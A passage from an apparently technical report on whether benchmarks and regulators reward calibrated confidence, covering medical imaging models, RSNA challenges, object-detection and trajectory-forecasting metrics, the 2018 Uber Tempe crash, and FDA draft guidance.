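Han and colleagues recommend the Top Weighted Score, but part of its good calibration comes from simply lowering confidence. The score is the product of two numbers that are at most 1, so it can't exceed either of them, and lowering an overconfident model's scores tends to reduce ECE. Temperature scaling might do the same for the plain stated confidence. The entropy score isn't a probability either. If a model splits its attempts evenly between two diagnoses, the entropy score is 0.57, although each diagnosis got only half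 the votes.

The sample is also small, at 94 cases. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.07 to 0.12 on that many cases, depending on how many of the ten bins it filled, so GPT-5's best value of 0.098 may reflect only sampling noise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.074 to 0.211. The estimate lies near the bottom of that range because resampling adds noise, which raises ECE. Han and colleagues devised the Top Weighted Score after seeing the same 94 cases, and they say it needs testing on new data.

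GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to give one answer and about 29 minutes to give 20. GPT-4o gave 20 in two minutes. Han and colleagues found that about ten attempts were enough for stable results. Developers can shorten the wait by running attempts in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

Training can also improve the confidence a model states. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* presents ConRad, a method that trains report-writing models by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the logarithmic scoring rule. This rule is log loss with the sign reversed, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the model's true chance of being right. RadLE's linear rule, used as a reward, would instead train the model to state confidence at one end of the scale or the other. ConRad substantially improved calibration, and its scores for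 whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgements. A hospital could use such scores to send a doubtful report, or only its doubtful sentences, to a radiologist. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, on a commercial model specialised for radiology, also treats calibrated confidence as one of the capabilities to develop and evaluate.

### How often is the most accurate model also the best calibrated?

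In comparisons of medical models that report both accuracy and calibration, the most accurate model usually does not have the lowest ECE. EfficientNet was the most accurate on thyroid cells, but MedSigLIP was better calibrated. On the brain MRI questions in the first section, Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate of six models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma. On the ultrasound quizzes, Gemini-3-Pro was both the most accurate and the best calibrated under two of five ways of measuring confidence. The main exception is the study of four medical image collections in an earlier section, where the convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

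These few studies measure accuracy in different ways and use little or no recalibration, so it would be rash to summarize them as a percentage. Proper scores also rank models differently from accuracy less often than ECE does, because they reflect errors as well as calibration. Gemini-3-Pro had a lower (better) Brier score than GPT-5 with four of the five confidence scores, and Gemma-4-12B had a lower one than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of the three comparisons, only the thyroid study had a less accurate model with a clearly better Brier score, and the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

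### Competitions that score probabilities

For years, some competitions have ranked entries by the probabilities they predict. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has used log loss in several of its yearly AI challenges, including those on bleeding in the skull (2019), neck fractures (2022) and wear in the lower spine (2024). Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so entrants have a strong reason to avoid false certainty.

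RSNA weights its log loss, however, which changes the probabilities a model should report to score best. In the 2024 challenge, entrants graded narrowing in the spine as normal or mild, moderate, or severe, with weights of 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the true probabilities for a patient are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.70, 0.40 and 0.40. Dividing these by their sum, 1.5, gives 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27, which minimise the expected weighted loss. A winning model should therefore report a 27% chance of severe narrowing when the real chance is 10%. The organisers chose the weights to make severe cases count for more, which is reasonable in a contest. But a hospital that adopted the winner would have to undo the weighting before treating the scores as risks.

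The 2023 challenge, on screening mammograms, used a probabilistic version of F1 that weights each case by its predicted probability, which has much the same effect as RadLE's linear rule. Many entrants found they could raise their scores by rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1, so the contest rewarded them for discarding information that a doctor would need on a doubtful mammogram. The 2025 challenge, on brain aneurysms, used AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

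The public leaderboards show only the official measure, so readers cannot tell from them whether ranking by accuracy would have produced different winners. Log loss by itself probably did not change the top places much, since all serious entrants knew the rule and could adjust their models' scores to suit it. Among entries adjusted this way, the order depends mainly on refinement.

The 2024 CURVAS challenge dealt more directly with disagreement between experts. Entrants had to outline the liver, kidneys and pancreas on abdominal CT scans. Three annotators had outlined the same organs on every scan. The organisers scored the overlap between the outlines, the ECE against the annotators' labels, and how well the predicted organ volumes matched the spread of the annotators' volumes.

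ECE is easy to misread here because it averages over voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan. If a model is perfectly calibrated on the 99% of voxels that are obvious, but overconfident by 0.30 on the 1% along the edges where the annotators disagree, its ECE is only 0.003. The organisers therefore separated the areas where all annotators agreed from those where they disagreed.

Seven teams took part. The organisers reported that better-calibrated entries tended to produce better outlines, and that the best entries did well on both. So counting confidence did not overturn the ranking the way it did on RadLE 2.0, although seven entries are a small basis for a general rule.

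## What do driving benchmarks reward?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", alternated between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it had little basis for predicting that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

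The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Its timeline lists labels and predicted paths without confidence scores, so we cannot tell from it whether the system was overconfident. Still, a car can slow down while the classification is unsettled only if it receives probabilities for "cyclist", "pedestrian" and "vehicle" rather than just the top label. The main public driving benchmarks give developers little reason to get those probabilities right, because most of them use only the order of the confidence scores.

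### Average precision ignores the size of the scores

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Testers usually count a box as right if its label is correct and it overlaps enough with the true box around a real object. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and often require at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

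Average precision (AP) combines the two. Testers sort the boxes by score, go down the list, and note the precision each time they reach a right box. They then average these values over all the real objects, with a zero for each object the detector missed. Suppose an image shows three pedestrians and a detector returns four boxes:

| Box | Right? | Score | Precision down to this box | Score squared |
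|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 1/1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | No | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 0.40 | 2/4 | 0.16 |

The detector found two pedestrians and missed the third, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3 = 0.56. Squaring every confidence score leaves the boxes in the same order, so AP is still 0.56. But the average confidence drops from 0.68 to 0.49, and a car with an operating threshold of 0.5 now reacts to one pedestrian instead of two.

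The same holds for any correction that preserves the order of the scores. On Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that recalibration cut a detector's calibration error from 0.153 to about 0.02 and its Brier score from 0.176 to 0.142. The area under the precision-recall curve, which AP measures, stayed at 0.920, so a leaderboard based on AP would have shown no improvement. Detectors also estimate the uncertainty in a box's position, and recalibrating those estimates does not affect detection accuracy either, as *Can We Trust You?* (2019) notes for a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.

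AP also rewards a detector for adding doubtful boxes, even though a car could not brake for all of them. Wrong boxes at the bottom of the list cannot lower the precision further up, and an occasional correct one raises AP. If the detector above adds 51 boxes with a score of 0.01 and only the last of them finds the third pedestrian, AP rises from 0.56 to 0.57. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) count this among AP's main drawbacks in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*.

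### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes benchmark, recorded in Boston and Singapore, tests 3D detection, in which the system must place each object in metres around the car. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, describe its rules. A box matches an object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground. Testers compute AP with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then average over the limits and the ten classes to get the mean average precision (mAP). Five further measures give the errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (such as whether a vehicle is parked) for the matched boxes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is

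NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10

where the sum runs over the five errors. A system with an mAP of 0.40 and an average error of 0.30 would score (2.0 + 3.5)/10 = 0.55. Nothing in the formula measures calibration.

Deniz and Koçyiğit also measured how much extra boxes improve benchmark results. When they lowered the minimum score for reporting a box from 0.5 to 0.2, their system reported 277,291 boxes instead of 143,012, mAP rose by 0.031, and NDS rose by 0.013. The test scenes contain only about 122,000 objects that count toward the results, so at least 155,000 of the 277,291 boxes matched none of them. Most of the gain came from small objects such as pedestrians and motorcycles, so some of the additional boxes were useful, but the car's developers would still have to work out which ones.

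### When is a detection right?

Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, because a detector can fail to report an object at all. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, point out that a missed object has no confidence score. Their measure, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), therefore replaces the accuracy in each bin of ECE with precision, so that 90 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 should be right. Suppose a street scene dataset has 100 pedestrians, and a detector reports 50 boxes at 0.9, of which 45 are right. Its D-ECE is 0, although it missed 55 pedestrians. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) similarly criticizes measures based on precision for ignoring everything that the detector classified as background, which includes the missed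 objects.

D-ECE can also average out errors that depend on where an object is in the image. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error on everyday photographs grew towards the edges. They note that this matters in traffic, where a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears at the edge.

The overlap rule also affects the result. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) gives the example of a person who occupies 4 by 12 pixels in a drone's infrared image. A box of the right size that is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically has an IoU of 0.30, so it counts as wrong at the usual limit of 0.5. On a person of 32 by 96 pixels, the same shift leaves an IoU of about 0.87. A measure based on the distance between the boxes gives 0.87 in both cases. Of the detections in the paper's diagnostic data that failed the IoU limit and had no other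 person nearby, 83.8% passed by the distance measure. These are drone images, but a distant pedestrian in a car's camera is also only a few pixels wide, so the rule may determine whether a high confidence score for such a box is justified or overconfident.

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, put these choices into one definition. Let S be the score of a box and Z a number from 0 to 1 for how correct it is. The detector is calibrated if

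average of Z among boxes with S = s is s, for every s

If Z is 1 above an IoU limit and 0 below it, this is the condition that D-ECE is based on. If Z is the IoU itself, confidence must match the expected overlap. Testers must also choose how many boxes to keep and the minimum score to count, so two calibration figures for the same detector are comparable only if all these settings are the same.

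### A corrected test protocol

Several studies have claimed large gains from training methods meant to improve detectors' calibration. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, found faults in the tests behind these claims. Researchers typically computed D-ECE on boxes with scores above 0.30 but AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two numbers described different sets of detections. The fixed cut-off also favoured some detectors. Of five detectors compared, one had the worst D-ECE at 0.30 but the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, a leading training method, beat temperature scaling at 0.30 but at none of the other thresholds.

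The comparisons also put recalibration at a disadvantage, because researchers had fitted the corrections on images from a different dataset than the one they tested on. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with isotonic regression on a detector called D-DETR, then fitted the same correction on suitable images. They tested on everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

| Version | Images used for the correction | D-ECE | AP |
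|---|---|---|---|
| D-DETR | None | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| Cal-DETR | None | 8.7% | 44.4% |
| D-DETR with isotonic regression | Another dataset | 14.2% | 44.1% |
| D-DETR with isotonic regression | COCO | 1.3% | 44.1% |

Recalibration with the right images worked far better than the special training method and did not change AP, but recalibration with the wrong images did harm. Researchers had also put the baseline detector at a disadvantage on Cityscapes by training it with settings meant for a dataset about 40 times as large. With longer training and larger images, plain D-DETR's D-ECE fell from 13.8% to 2.9% and its AP rose from 26.8% to 36.1%. It then outperformed an equally well trained Cal-DETR on both measures.

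The corrected protocol first chooses an operating threshold for each detector, then measures accuracy and calibration on the boxes above it. It fits corrections on data like the test data and adds separate test sets with fog and other image damage. For accuracy it replaces AP with the localisation-recall-precision error:

LRP = (false boxes + missed objects + total position error of the right boxes) / (false boxes + missed objects + right boxes)

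Each correct box has a position error between 0 and 1, and a lower LRP is better. In the three-pedestrian example, a threshold of 0.5 keeps two correct boxes and one false one, so one pedestrian is missed. If each correct box has a position error of 0.2, LRP is (1 + 1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.60. With the squared scores and the same threshold, one correct box and one false one remain, two pedestrians are missed, and LRP rises to (1 + 2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.80.

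However, the protocol lets each detector have its own threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the squared scores would give the same three boxes and the same LRP as before. LRP therefore can't replace a calibration measure, so Kuzucu and colleagues also report their own version of one, which compares confidence with the average IoU and counts wrong boxes as 0. In one of their street images, a box overlapped a car with an IoU of 0.48. Their measure makes 0.48 the ideal confidence for that box, whereas the usual rule would make it 0, as if there were no car.

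This gives partial credit for a badly placed box, but it also changes what the score means. A score of 0.5 might describe an object that certainly exists but has a poorly placed box, or a perfectly placed box around something that may be only a shadow. A car should brake for the first and perhaps only slow down for the second, so it needs separate numbers for the chance that an object exists and the uncertainty of its position.

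### Rejecting a whole scene

Oksuz and colleagues had earlier proposed a broader test in which a "self-aware" detector must also accept or reject each image, depending on whether its detections are likely to be reliable. It must accept ordinary and mildly damaged images and give calibrated boxes for them. It may reject severely damaged images without penalty, and it must reject images that contain none of the kinds of object it was trained on.

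Detectors don't produce a confidence score for a whole image, so Oksuz and colleagues built one from the scores of individual boxes. With a Faster R-CNN detector trained on driving images, averaging the uncertainty (1 minus the score) of the three most confident boxes separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.973. Averaging over all boxes gave 0.841, probably because up to 100 mostly meaningless boxes outweighed the few good ones.

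The unfamiliar images included house numbers and nature photographs, which are easier to recognise as unfamiliar than an odd traffic scene would be. The method may also reject images of empty roads, which are among the safest scenes a car could meet. To choose the rejection threshold, the researchers blanked out every labelled object in ordinary images and treated the results as unfamiliar. An image of an empty road also produces no confident detections, so the method might treat it the same way.

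A detector can accept an image and still miss objects in it. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) summarise Oksuz and colleagues' results for a Faster R-CNN trained on one driving dataset and tested on another. At the chosen operating threshold, only 13.2% of its boxes were wrong, but it missed 58.1% of the objects.

### Five detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

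In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and calibration in bad weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They then tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC, a dataset of street scenes in bad weather and at night. In each cell, the first number is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the second is ECE.

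| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 / 0.016 | 0.61 / 0.013 | 0.43 / 0.014 | 0.46 / 0.015 | 0.26 / 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.67 / 0.020 | 0.67 / 0.013 | 0.51 / 0.016 | 0.51 / 0.017 | 0.32 / 0.014 |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.68 / 0.021 | 0.69 / 0.019 | 0.52 / 0.016 | 0.52 / 0.016 | 0.32 / 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 / 0.202 | 0.60 / 0.244 | 0.45 / 0.284 | 0.47 / 0.237 | 0.28 / 0.256 |
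| DETR | 0.28 / 0.438 | 0.27 / 0.531 | 0.18 / 0.548 | 0.21 / 0.539 | 0.10 / 0.579 |

YOLO11m was the most accurate detector, YOLOv8n had the lowest average ECE in bad weather, and Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather accuracy (80%). The three YOLO detectors differ so little in ECE that a buyer should choose among them on other grounds. Faster R-CNN is nearly as accurate as YOLOv8n but has more than ten times the calibration error. Calibration could matter in choosing between these two, but Mahin and colleagues did not recalibrate any detector, and doing so might have closed much of the gap.

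DETR's poor result is probably weak evidence about detectors of its type. All five detectors had the same learning rate and number of training rounds, and D-DETR's results on Cityscapes showed how much unsuitable training settings can harm both accuracy and calibration.

The YOLO detectors' ECE was slightly lower at night than on clear days, but this average can hide overconfidence in high-scoring boxes. Mahin and colleagues averaged ECE over all detections, and detectors often return many boxes with scores near 0. Suppose a detector returns 950 boxes at 0.01, about 1% of them right, and 50 boxes at 0.90, of which 60% are right. Its ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, about the same as the YOLO results, although the scores on the boxes that would make a car brake are 0.30 too high. The published figures don't show whether this happened with the YOLO detectors. ECE also leaves out objects the detector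 missed, and YOLOv8n's recall for buses at night was under 9%.

Some of the accuracy figures are noisy too. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and mAP gives each class equal weight. The clear images also come from a different dataset than the others, which may be why fog doesn't appear to reduce accuracy.

### The price of a fixed threshold

Taylor and colleagues studied how bad weather affects a car's decision about which detected boxes to act on. They set the operating threshold of a large YOLO detector on clear days so that it missed at most 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% at the same threshold. Lower thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

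They propose letting engineers state how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one missed object. The system should then keep a box when its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). A screening clinic can use the same rule to decide whom to recall, and the rule needs calibrated probabilities. A second model estimates these from the detector's outputs. Its ECE was 0.0011 on ordinary driving images. But on fog images from another dataset, 17% of the boxes with a stated probability near 9.1%, the cut-off for λ = 10, were real, so in fog the system would discard some boxes that it should keep. The detector returned no matching box for another 11 to 18% of objects, so no threshold could help with those.

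### 3D detectors on damaged data

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) added calibration measures to the nuScenes benchmark and tested two 3D detectors, the camera-based PETR and the lidar-based SECOND. They fitted several corrections on 40% of the clean validation data and tested them on the rest, then on data with ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption.

Their own method tries to detect when an object looks unfamiliar. Inside these detectors, a list of 256 numbers represents each possible object. The researchers modelled how these lists are distributed for correctly detected training objects, and let the temperature depend on how typical a new list is:

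T(object) = T × [1 + γ tanh(s × z)]

Here z is the difference between the list's density and the usual density, s sets how strongly the temperature responds, and γ limits the change. They adapted isotonic regression similarly. The table shows D-ECE averaged over twelve score thresholds, with a separate correction for each class.

| Detector | Correction | D-ECE, clean | D-ECE, corrupted | mAP, clean |
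|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR (cameras) | None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 38.3% |
| PETR | Temperature scaling | 5.3% | 10.3% | 38.3% |
| PETR | Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 38.3% |
| PETR | Isotonic with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 38.4% |
| SECOND (lidar) | None | 15.5% | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| SECOND | Temperature scaling | 7.8% | 13.4% | 54.5% |
| SECOND | Isotonic regression | 1.9% | 7.1% | 54.5% |
| SECOND | Isotonic with density | 1.8% | 6.9% | 54.4% |

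Before correction, SECOND is more accurate and PETR is better calibrated. After isotonic regression, SECOND leads on both, at least on clean data, just as the ResNet overtook LeNet on calibration after temperature scaling. SECOND's nuScenes score moved only from 63.57% to 63.58%, so the official benchmark would not have revealed the change in calibration.

On corrupted data, ordinary isotonic regression with a separate correction for each class cut D-ECE by 43% for PETR and 69% for SECOND. A density-aware version, which takes unfamiliarity into account, added little. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary recalibration is almost no better than no recalibration on such data. That is true of PETR with a single correction for all classes, which lowered D-ECE only from 13.0% to about 12%. The density-aware version helped more when they trained and corrected PETR on scenes from Boston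 and tested it in Singapore, where D-ECE was 10.1% without correction, 5.1% with isotonic regression and 3.6% with the density-aware version.

### MUSES and the pixels that annotators could not settle

A few driving datasets record where the image itself is ambiguous. ACDC marks pixels whose class is uncertain, although Mahin and colleagues used only its labelled objects. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) extends this to individual objects and introduces a score that depends on whether a model is uncertain where the image is ambiguous.

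MUSES has 2,500 street images from Switzerland, most of them taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. Annotators first labelled every pixel they could from the camera image alone. They then revised their labels using lidar, neighbouring video frames, an event camera (which records changes in brightness) and a recording of the same place on a clear day. A pixel counts as difficult if its class changed between the two stages or remained unknown, which was true of about a quarter of all pixels. A pixel also counts as difficult if its class is clear but it could belong to either of two adjacent cars. Unlike an annotator distribution, these difficulty labels do not show how the doubt is divided between the possible classes or objects.

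The task is panoptic segmentation, in which a model divides the whole image into regions such as road, sky and individual cars. The usual score, panoptic quality, adds up the IoU of all correctly matched regions and divides by the number of matches plus half the false and half the missed regions. The uncertainty-aware version modifies it as follows:

1. The model gives each pixel one confidence score for its class and another for which object it belongs to. A threshold turns each score into "sure" or "unsure".
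2. If the model is unsure about a pixel's class and annotators also found the class difficult, the pixel becomes a wildcard. If annotators found it easy, it counts as an error.
3. If the model is sure of the class but unsure of the object, the pixel becomes a wildcard only if the class is right and the pixel is difficult. Otherwise it counts as an error.
4. Predicted and real regions match if their IoU exceeds 0.5 with the wildcards left out. An unmatched real region also counts as found if wildcards cover more than half of it.
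5. Wildcards inside matched regions receive the correct labels, and the score is computed in the usual way.
6. The benchmark repeats this for 16 × 16 combinations of the two thresholds and averages the results.

Suppose a car covers 100 pixels, 60 of which are too dark to make out. A model labels the 40 visible pixels correctly and labels the dark ones as road. If it assigns high confidence to every pixel, the IoU is 0.40 and the car counts as missed. If it assigns low confidence to only the 60 dark pixels, and annotators also found them difficult, the metric treats those pixels as wildcards. The visible part then matches perfectly and the car counts as found. Assigning low confidence to 60 clearly visible pixels instead would not help.

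Brödermann and colleagues tested one camera-based model with three sets of confidence scores:

| Confidence scores | Uncertainty-aware score | Quality of matched regions | Recognition of regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full confidence everywhere | 46.9 | 78.3 | 58.0 |
| The model's own | 44.3 | 80.2 | 53.6 |
| Perfect map of difficult pixels | 75.2 | 89.7 | 83.7 |

The model would have scored higher if it had reported full certainty everywhere instead of its own confidence. Its lower confidence in some places improved the outlines of the regions it matched, but it lost more from low confidence on pixels that annotators found easy. The perfect map's score of 75.2 is an upper limit that no model is likely to reach, because that map used the annotators' own markings.

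The result doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated in the usual sense, because MUSES measures whether low-confidence pixels are the ones that annotators found difficult, not whether pixels with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Averaging over thresholds also rewards extreme confidence scores. An easy pixel with a confidence of 0.9 counts as an error at every threshold above 0.9, so a model does best by giving a confidence of 1 to pixels that are probably easy and close to 0 to pixels that are probably difficult. RadLE's linear points rule creates much the same incentive. Even so, MUSES, unlike AP, gives developers a reason to find the parts of an image that can't be identified from camera data.

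### Forecasting where others will go

After detecting other road users, a self-driving car must predict where they will go. Benchmarks let a model submit several possible paths, because a driver approaching a junction may turn or continue. A common measure, minFDE, is the distance in metres between the vehicle's actual final position and the closest predicted endpoint. It ignores the probability the model assigns to each path, so a model that rates the right path as very unlikely gets the same score as if it had rated that path most likely.

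Argoverse 2, a benchmark that the company Argo AI released in 2021, ranks entries by a measure that charges for misplaced probability:

Brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the model gave to the closest path. If that path ends 1.2 metres off and had a probability of 0.3, the result is 1.2 + 0.49 = 1.69. A model that was 1.4 metres off but gave its path 0.8 gets 1.4 + 0.04 = 1.44 and ranks higher.

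The Argoverse penalty is closer to a proper scoring rule than anything in the detection benchmarks, but it is proper only when there are two possible paths. The full Brier score also penalises the probability placed on each of the wrong paths, and Argoverse omits those terms. For example, if a model predicts six paths, one with a true probability of 0.5 and five with 0.1 each, reporting the true probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.53. Reporting 0.80 for the most likely path and 0.04 for each of the others lowers the expected penalty to about 0.48. A model can therefore score better by overstating the probability of the most likely path, and a car that relied on that probability would be poorly prepared for the others.

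Waymo's forecasting challenge has used a form of mean average precision (mAP) instead. This metric sorts predicted paths by confidence within groups such as left turns and straight driving, so only the order of the confidence scores within each group matters, not their values, as in object detection.

These measures score each forecast separately, so they don't capture how often a prediction changes. Frequent changes were part of the problem in Tempe. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) evaluates both calibration and the "flip-rate", which is how often the predicted manoeuvre changes. Its system predicts whether a driver on a motorway will keep to the lane or move left or right. The system updates its previous probabilities with new evidence from each video frame, at 25 frames per second, instead of starting afresh each time. This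 makes abrupt changes less frequent.

The same updating could make an object's classification more stable, provided that the evidence from each frame is calibrated. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of a cyclist, 20% of a pedestrian and 10% of a vehicle, and the next frame favours "vehicle" over each of the other two by 3 to 1. Multiplying and rescaling gives 58%, 17% and 25%, so "cyclist" is still the most likely label. If an overconfident classifier reports the same evidence as 30 to 1, the chance of a vehicle rises to 77% and the label changes to "vehicle".

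### Does better calibration make driving safer?

None of these studies connected a recalibrated detector to a driving system and counted collisions. They scored detectors on recorded data, where a detector's confidence cannot affect what the car does or what its sensors record next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a real or simulated car, so a late reaction can cause a collision.

Closed-loop tests and crash rates are arguably the right criteria, because safety depends on the whole vehicle. An overconfident detection of a parked car behind the vehicle may not matter, and engineers who know that a detector is overconfident can raise its threshold. In Tempe, the software also suppressed hard braking for a second after it recognised the danger, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode. A detection benchmark would not have revealed either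 decision.

Crash rates are of little use for choosing between two detectors before a car goes on the road. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Engineers would have to start again after a major change to the software. Simulation is faster, but a detector may be more or less confident on rendered images than on real ones, so its calibration may differ on real roads.

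A direct test of whether calibration affects driving would run the same driving system with two versions of one detector, whose confidence scores differ in size but rank detections in the same order. Both versions would have the same AP, so any difference in collisions or needless braking would come from calibration. There would be no difference if the system used a single threshold that engineers tuned separately for each version. Better calibration could help when the threshold has to vary with speed and traffic, or when the car combines probabilities from several sensors.

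## What do regulators and reporting standards require?

None of the main rules for medical imaging software or self-driving cars sets a minimum level of calibration. A draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two sets of recommendations for researchers contain the clearest requests for calibration evidence, but none of these documents is binding. Manufacturers of self-driving cars have to show that the whole vehicle is safe, and they decide whether to include a detector's confidence scores in their safety argument.

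### FDA's draft guidance

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a medical device that uses AI. FDA still marked it as a draft on its website in July 2026. The final version was on the lower-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the work plan of FDA's device centre, and it may differ greatly from the draft if it appears. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), FDA Commissioner Makary plans to drop at least half of the agency's guidances on software or digital health, but he did not say which.

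In its draft, FDA calls diagnostic accuracy "the key performance assessment" for a diagnostic device. FDA uses the term for more than the share of correct answers; it also includes sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct).

The draft recommends calibration evidence mainly for products that output a risk. For devices that give a continuous score for a patient's risk of disease, it suggests methods including a calibration plot and decision curve analysis. Devices that predict the future course of an illness "may need" a calibration analysis. This advice applies to products such as Clairity Breast, which FDA authorised in 2025 to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. The draft also recommends that manufacturers provide "an explanation of any calibration of the model output", which would cover a fitted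 temperature.

The draft's examples of performance measures for a product's label include AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but no calibration measure. A company whose product only displays "cancer" or "no cancer" could therefore follow the advice without measuring calibration, even if the network computes a probability internally. (Readers who search the draft for "calibration" will also find it used for the routine adjustment of equipment, which has nothing to do with confidence scores.)

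### What FDA means by uncertainty

The FDA also wants to know how uncertain a device's outputs are, but most of what it recommends would not reveal overconfidence. It recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates. An interval of 83% to 85% for sensitivity shows how much the estimate might change with another sample of patients, but a doctor can't use it to identify which scans the model is unsure about.

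The draft also suggests repeatability studies, in which testers measure the same patient several times to see how much the output varies. A model that scores an ambiguous lesion at 0.99 every time would get a perfect result, even if half of dermatologists called the lesion harmless.

One recommendation comes closer to covering calibration. The public summary of an authorised device should describe "the statistical confidence level of predictions" and other measures of uncertainty, "as applicable". A manufacturer could meet this with a calibration curve, but probably also with ordinary confidence intervals.

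The FDA's sample summary shows how little a buyer may learn about individual predictions. It describes a fictional product that reads electrocardiograms and reports that "Disease X" is present or unlikely, or displays an error message. On 25,000 patients, 20% of whom had the disease, the product's sensitivity was 84%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 55%. A doctor could assign each positive result a probability of 0.55, but only where the disease is as common as it was in the test group. At 2% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 9%.

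The draft does directly address one problem with ambiguous inputs, which is that some products discard images they judge to be of low quality. FDA compares two hypothetical skin apps that use the same diagnostic model. The app that discards more images may look better only because it avoids the hard cases. FDA recommends a check that assumes the model would have failed on every discarded image. If an app rejects 100 of 1,000 images and is right on 855 of the other 900, its accuracy is 95% on the images it kept and 85.5% under this assumption. Discarding images could also make the model seem better calibrated than it is, since the rejected images may be those on which it is most overconfident.

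### Binding US rules and public clearance summaries

Section 892.2060 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets binding FDA requirements for software that helps radiologists diagnose suspected cancers. It requires tests showing that the software improves readers' performance, based on "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures". Its examples of these measures include the receiver operating characteristic curve, sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and the diagnostic likelihood ratio, but not calibration.

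Public summaries follow the same pattern. Those for software that assists a diagnosis usually compare readers' AUROC with and without the software. Those for triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list, usually give sensitivity, specificity and the time saved. For example, the 2018 summary for ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, reports a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% on 300 scans. It contains no calibration curve, which the product didn't need in order to send an alert.

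Most imaging software reaches the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This probably helps keep calibration out of the summaries, because if only sensitivity and specificity were reported for the older product, manufacturers would naturally compare those figures.

Reader studies could catch some of the harm from overconfidence, because they test doctors and software together. If a displayed score of 97% led readers to accept wrong suggestions, their results would be worse. But a study can catch this only if it includes enough doubtful cases and shows readers the scores as they would see them in the clinic.

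Chatbots that interpret images may eventually face different tests. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that creates no new duties but invites comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

### The EU's AI Act

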